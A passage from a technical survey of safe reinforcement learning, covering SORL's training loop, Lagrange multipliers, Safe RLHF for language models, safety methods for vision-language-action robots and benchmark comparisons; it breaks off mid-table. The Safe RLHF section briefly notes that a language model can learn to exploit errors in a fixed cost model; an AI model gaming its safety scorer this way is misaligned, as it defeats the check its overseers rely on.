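SCPO deliberately starts with such a pessimistic critic, which is reasonable if the cost term guides the agent. On Circle and Reach, $\beta$ was 0, so the agent lacked that guidance until the critic classified some behaviour as safe. The later methods start leniently. Zhang and Guo double the cost limit at first and tighten it over 1.5 million steps. They found that a fixed limit led to much lower reward on one of the two tasks they checked. Chane-Sane's and Belmonte-Baeza's teams cap $\delta$ for their softer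 constraints at 0.05 early on and later raise the cap to 0.25. Jaeger and colleagues keep a factor above 0 for offences an untrained car can't avoid. These teams all trained in simulators, so the extra violations did no damage.

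## The complete training loop and its base algorithm

Every method described so far adds its parts to a loop that collects data and trains an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. SORL is a convenient example because it adds only a few lines to soft actor-critic. In their experiments, Honari and colleagues switched off pre-training for every method, so the safety critics start out untrained.

### One step of SORL

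At each time step, the published pseudocode does the following:

1. The actor samples an action for the current state.
2. Two safety critics estimate its risk, and the algorithm keeps the larger estimate.
3. The robot carries out the action, and the environment returns the next state, the reward and the safety signal.
4. The algorithm updates the lowest and highest rewards so far, then recalculates the terminal penalty $C$ and the significance factor $\lambda$.
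5. It shapes the reward, or replaces it with $-C$ if the step ended in a violation.
6. It stores the state, action, safety signal, shaped reward and next state in the main replay buffer. After a violation, it also stores them in a second buffer.
7. It trains the actor and the two reward critics on the main buffer.
8. It trains the safety critics on both buffers.

The robot always carries out the proposed action, because the risk estimate changes only the reward.

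Take the settings from the earlier example: a reward discount of 0.99, a safety discount of 0.6, a horizon of 10 and a target of 50 for $\Delta$. If rewards have ranged from −1 to 1, $C$ is 1.21 and $\lambda$ is 0.853. The walking robot now proposes a long stride, and the safety critics estimate its risk at 0.24 and 0.30. The robot stays up and earns 1.2, a new maximum, so $C$ rises to 1.23 and $\lambda$ to 0.857. The shaped reward is

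$$\hat r = (1 - 0.857 \times 0.30) \times 1.2 \approx 0.89$$

The buffer stores 0.89 and discards the original 1.2.

Suppose a later training batch includes this stride. If the lower of the two target networks' estimates for the next action is 30 and the entropy bonus is 0.2, the reward critics' target is $0.89 + 0.99 \times 30.2 \approx 30.8$. With the original reward, it would have been 31.1. The safety critics' target is 0.6 times the predicted risk of the next action. If that risk is 0.6, the target is 0.36, so the estimate for the stride should rise from 0.30. The actor then learns from the reward critics and never uses the safety critics directly.

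If the next stride ends in a fall, both buffers receive a reward of −1.23, or about −123 with the correction for a one-time penalty. The pseudocode stores the safety signal of the state the step leads to, so the safety critics' target for this stride is 1. Under this convention, the step from D in the corridor with a pit would have a value of 1 instead of 0.6, and the other estimates would be higher by the same factor. Anyone who copies a discount or threshold from another implementation should check which convention it follows.

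### The second buffer

Falls become rare as the robot improves, so random batches seldom contain one. The second buffer lets the algorithm add falls to every batch used to train the safety critics.

The pseudocode describes the safety critics' data only as the union of the two buffers. Since the main buffer also receives every fall, the second buffer matters only if the algorithm samples from it separately or if the main buffer has discarded old falls. Oversampling falls inflates the risk estimates, which in SORL also lowers the reward. If the critics learn a risk of 0.5 for a stride that ends in a fall 10% of the time, a reward of 1.2 becomes 0.69 instead of 1.10. The significance factor doesn't correct for this because it doesn't depend on the sampling ratio.

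### How the parts affect each other

SORL trains its policy on a shaped reward that depends on the safety critics, whose targets depend on the policy's next action. The reward can therefore change as the policy learns, whereas in ordinary soft actor-critic the environment's reward stays the same.

This can cause cycles. Suppose a fast stride earns 1, and a careful step earns 0.7 with a risk of 0.05. If the policy takes one fast stride after another, each has a risk of 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.857, the fast stride has a shaped reward of 0.57 and the careful step 0.67, so the policy moves towards careful steps. Once the policy mostly takes careful steps, a fast stride is usually followed by careful ones, so its estimated risk drops to 0.1 and its shaped reward rises to 0.91. The policy then moves back to fast strides, and their risk rises again.

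If every part of the training loop changes gradually, the policy may settle on a mixture of fast and careful steps. If the safety critics lag behind the policy, the policy may swing between fast and careful steps, much as it would with a badly tuned Lagrange multiplier. SORL's safety theorem applies to the best policy under the shaped reward and doesn't show that the training loop converges.

### Shaped rewards go out of date

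Each shaped reward in the buffer was calculated using the safety critics, $C$, and $\lambda$ as they were at the time of the step, so it can become outdated when they change. For example, after the estimated risk of the long stride rises from 0.30 to 0.36, its reward should be 0.83, but the buffer still contains 0.89.

The error can be much larger for early data. If the safety critics end in a sigmoid, as in Recovery RL, untrained critics output about 0.5 for every action, so they reduce all positive rewards by the same fraction. The terminal penalty can also start too low. If the first rewards range from −0.2 to 0.5, $C$ is 0.27, compared with 1.21 later. Robots tend to fall most often early in training, so many of the stored falls may have the smallest penalties. A run of a million steps discards none of this data if the buffer holds a million transitions, which is a common size.

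*PEBBLE* (2021) deals with the same problem in a system that learns its reward from human preferences. A person compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict which clip the person prefers. The algorithm recalculates every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes. In an ablation on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs and 1,400 comparisons per run, recalculating the rewards significantly improved performance.

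*PEBBLE* relabels the whole buffer, which is practical because its reward model changes only after a round of feedback. SORL's safety critics change at every step, so it would take less computation to store the original reward and the safety signal, as Calian and colleagues do with reward and cost, and calculate the shaped reward whenever the algorithm draws a batch. This would require one extra pass through each safety critic per batch.

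Recalculating also speeds up the feedback loop, because any change in the safety critics immediately affects the rewards of all past steps. Calculating the rewards with the critics' slowly changing target networks would reduce this effect.

### When to update each part

If the method uses a Lagrange multiplier, the loop also updates it, and it should change more slowly than the policy, as in RCPO. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) updates the policy and multiplier in parallel because fully training the policy for each multiplier value could take too much computation.

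Published settings vary widely. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares safe reinforcement learning methods for driving. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses soft actor-critic with a multiplier as a baseline, and *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same method to train agents for video games.

| Task | Actor's learning rate | Critics' learning rate | Multiplier's learning rate | Multiplier update |
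|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (*SafeRL-Kit*) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | No extra delay listed |
| Speed limits and circles (*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | After each episode |
| Reaching a goal (*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*) | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | At every training update after 100,000 steps |
| Small arena (*Direct Behavior Specification*) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | Every 2,000 steps |
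| Large open world (*Direct Behavior Specification*) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | Every step |

How fast a multiplier changes depends on both its learning rate and how often the algorithm updates it. In the arena, the learning rate was 600 times as high as in the open world, but the algorithm updated the multiplier only once every 2,000 steps. The actor's learning rate can matter just as much. In one of the goal tasks, raising it from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return to about zero.

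**Why multipliers need recent data.** Soft actor-critic can reuse an old step because the recorded next state and reward are still valid examples of what that action does. The algorithm only has to draw the next action from the current policy. But the multiplier depends on how often the current policy fails, and episodes from older policies don't show this.

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the robot fell in 30% of its first 1,000 episodes but now falls in 5%. After 1,000 episodes with the better policy, the average over all the data is 17.5%, so the multiplier keeps rising although the robot already meets the limit. The average would take another 3,000 episodes to drop to 10%.

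*Direct Behavior Specification* reports this kind of overshoot when the multiplier changed often and its data came mostly from older policies. In the arena, the algorithm therefore updates the multiplier using only the latest 2,000 steps. It also trains the actor and critics once every 200 steps, so the policy changes about ten times while the robot collects this data. Training at every step would make better use of the robot's experience, but the 2,000 steps would then come from 2,000 slightly different policies.

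Soft actor-critic already has one multiplier that works well with old data, the temperature on its entropy bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this temperature comes from the same Lagrangian method. The algorithm can calculate the current policy's entropy in any stored state without moving the robot, but it can't calculate the number of falls that way.

The algorithm can also set the multiplier from the cost critic's average estimate for the current policy's actions in stored states, as Zhang and colleagues do in *SafeRL-Kit*. This allows frequent updates, but critic errors then affect the multiplier too. According to *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these estimates tend to be too low because the actor is trained to choose actions with a low estimated cost, which favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The Bellman updates then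 spread these errors to other states. In the paper's test, soft actor-critic with a plain multiplier severely underestimated costs and often broke its constraint. To correct this, the paper trains the policy on an upper confidence bound for the cost.

For robots that act from camera images, *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that this bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, and switched to the measured cost of each training episode. *SGPC* (November 2026) tries to stabilise the policy itself by adding another constraint to the actor's update.

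SORL's $\lambda$ depends only on the range of rewards, so SORL doesn't need fresh failure data, and $\lambda$ doesn't rise if the robot starts to fall more often.

### Changing the base algorithm

Honari and colleagues state that SORL can use any base algorithm that doesn't need a model of the environment. With PPO, SORL would collect a batch with the current policy and shape the batch's rewards with the current safety critics. It would then update the policy and discard the batch, so the shaped rewards would not go out of date.

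A Lagrangian version of PPO can also measure the policy's cost directly from the batch. It estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, which is the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average in that state. The actor then follows the combined advantage

$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A_R - \lambda \hat A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

Stooke and colleagues also rescale by dividing by $1+\lambda$. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) works with the same kind of data. Each of its updates can change the policy only slightly, so the latest safety estimates remain a reasonable guide to the new policy.

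The drawback of on-policy algorithms is the amount of data they need. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang et al.) reports that earlier software for safe reinforcement learning needed tens of millions of steps because its algorithms were on-policy. A robot that falls once every 1,000 steps would fall 20,000 times in 20 million steps, but only 1,000 times in a million. On-policy algorithms also discard each batch after using it, including the falls, which are the examples a safety critic needs most. An algorithm can keep these examples by training the policy on new data and the safety critic on a replay buffer.

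Model-based methods such as SMBPO can use a learned model to generate new steps with the current policy whenever they need them, so some of the falls happen only in the model. But a policy trained this way may still be unsafe in situations that the model predicts badly.

| Base algorithm | Data for the policy | Shaped rewards | Data for the multiplier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Old and new steps | Go out of date unless recalculated | Recent episodes, kept separately, or the critic's estimate | Errors from old data and biased critics |
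| PPO and TRPO | The latest batch | Always recent | The same batch | Many more steps, and so usually more violations |
| Model-based | Mostly predicted steps | Recent if the model generates new steps often | Predicted or real costs | Failures that the model doesn't predict |

### Safe RLHF

Large language models can also learn under a safety constraint. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A harmful answer does no damage if only the training program processes it, so the number of violations during training matters less than it does for a robot. This makes PPO a practical choice.

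In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single comparison mixes helpfulness with safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separates the two. Annotators first decide whether each answer is harmful, using 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

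The reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and each label $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term trains the model to rank the answers. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it.

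If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one has a cost of −1, the loss is about 0.49. Raising both costs by 3 would leave the ranking term unchanged but increase the total loss to about 2.18, because the harmless answer would then have a positive cost. The labels therefore give a cost of 0 a fixed meaning, which is necessary for setting a limit on cost.

**The training objective.** Dai and colleagues want every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to enforce, they require the average cost to be at most $-d$ and use PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The reward and cost models score only the finished answer, so every token before the last one gets a reward and a cost of 0 from them. PPO's advantage estimates spread the final scores over the earlier tokens.

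At every token, a further penalty based on KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting point. Dai and colleagues add half of this term to the reward and subtract the other half from the cost. If $k$ is the term, which is negative on average, and $\beta$ its weight, the combined signal for the last token is

$$\frac{\big(R + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big) - \lambda\big(C - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

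The weight on this term is therefore $\beta/2$ whatever the value of the multiplier.

The multiplier's update uses a moving average of the cost model's recent scores:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C + d)$$

In the second round of training, $d$ was 3, the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the multiplier started at 0.5. An average cost $\bar C$ of −1 would exceed the limit of −3 by 2 and raise the multiplier by 4%, to 0.52. The percentage change is proportional to the multiplier, so a multiplier that had dropped to 0.01 would rise by only 0.08% for the same excess. Updating the logarithm of the multiplier keeps the multiplier positive, but it can make the algorithm slow to respond after a long safe period.

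Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Human annotators judged 53% of the original model's answers to the test prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. People also rated the final model more helpful.

The reduction can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new data. A comparison with fixed weights gives better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward using seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to judge the results against the multiplier's. The highest and lowest weights favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier.

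The limit applies only to the average cost. If 95% of answers have a cost of −5 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −4.25, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though one answer in twenty is very harmful.

### How the cost model differs from a safety critic

The cost model scores an answer after the language model has finished it, so it takes the place of the environment's safety signal. A safety critic would estimate from an unfinished answer how likely the finished one is to be harmful. That estimate would depend on the current policy, because after the same first sentence one policy may refuse and another may give dangerous instructions. In Safe RLHF, the closest equivalent is the value estimate that PPO uses to calculate cost advantages. It predicts the final cost score, which is not a probability and can be negative.

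The cost model can't stop a dangerous answer halfway through. But the score it gives an answer doesn't depend on the policy, and Dai and colleagues retrain the cost model only between rounds, which avoids SORL's feedback loop within a round.

A fixed cost model has errors that the language model can learn to exploit. The cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, and about 85% in the next two. Collecting new labels each round can correct the cost model on the kinds of answers the current policy produces.

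### What has changed since 2025

Several later methods replace the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) first trains the language model under a deliberately strict cost limit. It then runs a separate safety test, which uses an upper confidence bound to allow for the chance that the sampled answers look safer than the model is. The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. If the scores come from a learned cost model, the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

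*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The trained model should exceed each cost level no more often than a reference model does. If the reference model exceeds a cost of 5 in 2% of its answers, the constraint rules out the example above, in which 5% of answers have a cost of 10. A weighted version can emphasize the worst outcomes, as CVaR does. If the reference model often gives harmful answers, the constraint allows the trained model to do so too.

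Other work changes the training algorithm. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles continuing conversations, while the original method handled only single answers. It needs no separate reward model and has a convergence proof. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses swings in the policy and multiplier with a convergence guarantee for the last policy, so an engineer wouldn't have to average the policies from the whole run.

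*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends separate labelling to models that also process images. Under its instructions, the judge ignores safety when scoring helpfulness and gives a bare refusal a score of 0.

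The original reward and cost models are still in use. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* used the released versions to test a new algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters.

### Robots that follow language instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The 2025 method SafeVLA trains them with a Lagrange multiplier. Physical violations matter again for these models, and camera images don't include a ready-made safety signal.

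Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, combine PPO with a reachability critic that learns from a replay buffer. The policy still learns from new data, while the critic can keep training on rare dangers. The critic also decides which goal the policy learns from in each state:

$$L = \zeta\,L_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

The switch $\zeta$ is 1 if the critic rates the policy's average action as safe and 0 if not. The policy learns only to do its task in safe states and only to increase the safety value in dangerous ones. The weight $\beta$ rises and falls like a Lagrange multiplier but affects only the dangerous states, so it doesn't make the robot cautious everywhere. However, if the critic wrongly rates the average action as safe, the policy gets no safety signal in that state.

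A separate vision-language model scores each image frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A simple classifier, trained with one label per episode, then converts the weighted scores into a safety margin. Every frame of an unsafe episode therefore gets the unsafe label, including frames from long before anything went wrong.

Tayal and Nambi's formula for the critic's target doesn't match their description of it. They write that an episode's last state should return its own margin, but the formula multiplies that margin by $1-\gamma$. With a discount of 0.99, a final margin of −0.5 would become −0.005. If the margins one and two steps earlier were 0.3 and 0.4, the value would be about −0.002 one step before the end and positive two steps before it, so the critic would give no warning two steps ahead. An implementation that uses the full final margin keeps both values close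 to −0.5.

Across five navigation and manipulation environments, *ShieldVLA* had 57% lower safety costs on average than SafeVLA, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

*SafeDojo* (2026) carries out the trial and error in a learned video model. From one starting image and instruction, the robot's policy proposes 16 sequences of movements, and the video model predicts what each would look like. One network scores progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at every step. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief danger still raises the cost of a long sequence that is otherwise safe.

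The method has no critic that predicts future reward or cost. It compares the 16 sequences with each other, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group, and $\eta$ is a multiplier that rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the costs, so a sequence with a cost of 0.02 in a group that averages 0.01 can get the same penalty as one with a cost of 0.8 in a group that averages 0.4. Only the multiplier separates the two cases, because it falls while average costs are low.

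On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target object, *SafeDojo* completed the task without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative. When the obstacles stood along the robot's path instead, a layout it hadn't trained on, it did only about as well as the best method without a learned model. It also had the best average results on five tasks with a real robot arm. The failures it learned from were only partly imaginary, because for each group of tasks the video model and the contact predictor trained on 750 simulated episodes with collisions and 750 without. The demonstrations on the real robot were all collision-free, so the contact predictor had no examples of real collisions.

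*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) takes a simpler approach, adding image-based scores to PPO with a multiplier. A frozen CLIP model scores how well each scene matches descriptions of good and bad behaviour. The good score changes the reward, and the average bad score helps set the multiplier. Safety improved, but the paper's subtitle describes the gains as coming "without anticipation". An average over many steps can make the policy more cautious overall, but it can't identify which action is about to cause a collision.

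## What side-by-side experiments show

Changing the base algorithm can matter as much as changing the safety method. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move forward under a low ceiling, using a Lagrange multiplier with two base algorithms. The humanoid earned a reward of 4,988 with soft actor-critic and 2,719 with PPO, and both policies stayed within the cost limit. A study that tested a new safety method on soft actor-critic and an old one on PPO could wrongly credit such a gap to the new method. Using the same base algorithm for every method avoids this mistake.

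### Recovery RL and five other safety methods

Thananjeyan and colleagues used soft actor-critic throughout. They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and five safety methods:

- a Lagrange multiplier on predicted risk
- SQRL
- risk-sensitive policy optimization (RSPO), which lowers the multiplier to 0 on a fixed schedule
- a fixed penalty for each violation
- the RCPO variant that subtracts predicted risk from the reward

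All the safety methods except the fixed penalty used a safety critic pre-trained on the same recorded failures, so the study mainly compares how the methods use their critics.

Four of the six simulated tasks involve steering around obstacles or through a maze, once using only images. The other two are the block-lifting tasks. Each method had ten seeds per task. The score covers the whole of training:

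$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. On the navigation tasks, it clearly beat the other methods whether or not its recovery policy used planning. On the block tasks, only the planning version did well, and it uses a learned model of the robot's movements that the other methods lack. The navigation results are therefore better evidence that handing control to a second policy helps.

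The ratio rewards an agent for avoiding its last few violations much more than for succeeding more often. The table shows some invented examples.

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 400 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 400 | 39 | 10 |
| 400 | 1 | 200.5 |
| 400 | 0 | 401 |

A robot that never moves gets a higher ratio than one with 300 successes and 400 violations. With the same number of successes, having 1 violation instead of 39 makes the ratio 20 times higher, and avoiding that last violation doubles it. Averaging over seeds adds to this effect. If nine runs have a ratio of 10 and one has no violations and a ratio of 401, the average is 49.

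The separate counts are easier to interpret. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on all six tasks. It also succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, on every task except block lifting with a moving obstacle.

Neither the ratio nor these counts include the violations recorded in the pre-training data. In the second navigation task, 778 of the 8,000 recorded transitions included a violation. Counting them would reduce the ratio from 401 to about 0.5 for an agent with 400 successes and no violations in training. The other methods with a safety critic used the same data, so they would keep their order but have much closer ratios. The fixed-penalty method used none of this data, so it could move ahead of them.

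The tuning may also have favoured Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose its safety discount and risk threshold first, then reused them for the other methods and tuned only those methods' weights. This keeps the critics comparable, but a discount that works well for switching between policies may not suit a multiplier. On the first block task and the image-based maze, the planning version also had its own discount and threshold.

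On a physical surgical robot, Recovery RL's ratio was about 3 times better. The robot had to guide its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. The team ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL only with the unconstrained agent and the Lagrange multiplier. The experiment therefore shows that Recovery RL can work on hardware, but not whether a simple penalty would have done as well.

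### SORL without pre-training

Honari and colleagues also built every method on soft actor-critic and used the same general settings for each. They tested the methods on seven simulated tasks: four running tasks, two in which a four-legged robot or a drone moves in a circle, and one in which a robot hand turns an egg.

The SORL paper compared SORL with a Lagrange multiplier, SQRL, RSPO, RCPO, Recovery RL without planning, and soft actor-critic with only the terminal penalty. SORL had the best return and the lowest failure rate on two tasks. On three others it failed less often than the other methods with comparable returns, and on the remaining two it had higher returns with a failure rate close to the lowest. The paper gives these results only as plots and doesn't state the number of seeds.

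The version with only the terminal penalty is the most useful comparison because it shows what the safety critic adds. But SORL also removes negative rewards where the predicted risk is near 0, which could change the return even without useful risk estimates. Testing SORL with a significance factor of 0 would separate the effect of removing these rewards from the effect of the risk estimates.

The terminal penalty may also have been too weak, if the penalty-only version applied it just once, as SORL's pseudocode does. A penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$, or one tuned for each task as $\Delta$ was, would have been a harder test for SORL.

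Switching off pre-training affects some methods more than others. Untrained safety critics estimate a risk of about 0.5 for every action. Honari and colleagues used the SMBPO study as a guide to settings, and its risk thresholds were 0.2 to 0.4. At those thresholds, Recovery RL would at first reject almost every action and hand control to a recovery policy that is also untrained. SQRL would fall back on whichever action its critic happened to rate least risky. SORL never blocks actions, so the robot could still explore.

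The ranking therefore shows how the methods compare when no failure data exist before training. It doesn't show that SORL beats Recovery RL with such data, and pre-training was critical in Recovery RL's own ablation, so the two studies can both be right about which method did best.

### How much the weights vary

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a separate weight for each penalty method on each task. For the two methods with a multiplier, they tuned the starting weight, which then changes during training.

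| Task | Lagrange multiplier | Fixed penalty | RCPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Navigation 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Maze | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Block lifting | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Block lifting, moving obstacle | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Maze from images | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In a sensitivity test on block lifting, the results of all three methods depended strongly on how the weight was set. For a given safety discount, Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of risk thresholds. This supports the claim that Recovery RL is easier to tune, although the test covered only one task.

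The SMBPO study tested starting weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on four simulated robots. The best weight for the Lagrange multiplier was 1,000 on the hopper and half-cheetah but 1 on the ant and humanoid. On the hopper, the best weight was 10 for RCPO and 1 for SQRL. Eight of the twelve chosen weights were the lowest or highest tested, so better values may lie outside that range.

In newer work, the fixed penalty weight selected also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept more than 75% of the unpenalised return. This weight was 1 in a grid world, 10 for a car navigation task and a half-cheetah, and 30 for a point robot and an ant.

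Tomilin and colleagues found adaptive multipliers less sensitive to their settings in tests with PPO. Costs stayed close to the limit for most settings, and reward depended mainly on the ordinary PPO settings. Their agents trained for 500 million steps, so a multiplier had a long time to recover from a bad starting value. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' study, every violation during that recovery lowered the score.

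### What the shared benchmarks measure

Shared benchmarks let different teams test their methods on the same tasks. In Safety Gym, simulated robots navigate among hazards. Safety-Gymnasium includes similar tasks and adds speed limits for running robots. Bullet Safety Gym, which supplied the drone task for SORL, offers further navigation tasks in a different physics simulator. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses all three suites.

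*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applied eight algorithms from OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, to operations research problems. One of them was soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier.

These benchmarks usually report the average return and the average total cost per episode. The usual cost limit is 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy can average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still count as safe. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reduced the limit to 0 and found that Lagrangian methods became unstable in training and could no longer earn a reasonable reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also sets the limit to 0 for the methods it compares, because the goal is to avoid violations almost entirely.

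Results from different studies are therefore hard to combine even when the tasks have the same name. The table shows results for soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier on four Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks. Keswani and colleagues used a limit of 25, while Rao and colleagues used a limit of 0 and added an adversary that disturbed the robot.

| Robot | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 | Return, limit 0 | Cost, limit 0 |
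|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 | 13.7 | 582 | 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,777 | 7.2 | 1,687 | 0.47 |
| Hopper | 935 | 18.6 | 1,027 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,582 | 28.2 | 433 | 0.60 |

A method can have a lower average cost but a higher cost in its worst episodes. Sootla and colleagues recorded costs during training on a car navigation task. TRPO with a plain multiplier had a mean cost of 16.7, and a version with PID control had a lower mean of 13.7. But the 99th-percentile cost was higher with PID control, at 83 compared with 64.

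### When a violation ends the episode

In Safety Gym, a robot can enter a hazard, incur a cost and continue to its goal. In the studies of Recovery RL, SORL and SMBPO, a violation ended the episode. Ending the episode suits failures that damage the robot, and it also prevents the agent from collecting more reward.

That does not deter the agent if the rewards are negative, as in the earlier example of −1 per move. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' navigation tasks, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and in the first two tasks the agent starts about 50 units away. If it gets one unit closer with every step, it loses $50 + 49 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}275$ on the way, ignoring the discount. If it hits an obstacle immediately, the episode ends and it avoids nearly all of that loss.

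A penalty must exceed about 1,275 to make the journey worthwhile, which may explain why the best weights in these two tasks were between 1,000 and 5,000. The block tasks have a similar incentive, because the robot loses 1 at every step until it lifts the block or the episode ends.

In SORL's running tasks, robots earn reward by moving forward, so a robot that runs well loses future reward when it falls, even without a penalty. Honari and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying up because it would have increased that loss. Even the unconstrained agent therefore has a reason to avoid falling, which makes it a stronger baseline in the running tasks than in the navigation tasks.

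### Independent comparisons

Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark has eight tasks at three difficulty levels. They tested ordinary PPO and seven existing safety methods, most of which build on PPO, with ten seeds each. For each method, the table shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and level had an average cost below 25, and in how many of those the method also earned the highest reward of all the safe policies.

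| Method | How it handles costs | Safe | Safe with highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Uses a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Uses a multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
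| FOCOPS | Limits how far each update can move the policy | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |

The comparison between PPOCost's fixed penalty and PPOLag's adaptive multiplier comes closest to isolating the effect of adapting the penalty. On the easiest level, both methods were safe on seven of the eight tasks. On the hardest level, PPOLag was safe on all eight, while PPOCost was safe on only two. PPOLag's main weakness was its low reward.

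The ranking of the methods also depends on ordinary PPO settings. On a task where a robot pushes a block, FOCOPS earned more reward than PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of those three rose from 25–34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. Uneven tuning, which Hamilton and colleagues criticised, could therefore produce a gap this large.

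**Filters and shaped rewards.** CRAX doesn't test methods that reject actions or use a safety critic to shape the reward, so it can't confirm the results for SQRL, Recovery RL or SORL. An older benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), includes methods that correct the policy's actions in a separate layer. These methods did well with robot arms, where Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, but had trouble learning safe behaviour with more complex robots such as the ant. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall.

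Rao and colleagues tested their own method against two baselines, a safety filter and soft actor-critic with a multiplier. Across 11 environments, the filter had a lower average cost than the multiplier baseline in nine and the same cost in two. Its return was higher in five, lower in five and the same in one. With a cost limit of 0, the filter was therefore safer without a consistent loss of reward. These results are useful for comparing the two baselines, but they are not independent evidence for Rao and colleagues' own method.

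Several studies have tested plain multipliers and PID control on the same base algorithm. The table shows how often the trained policies stayed within a cost limit of 25.

| Base algorithm | Study | Plain multiplier | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
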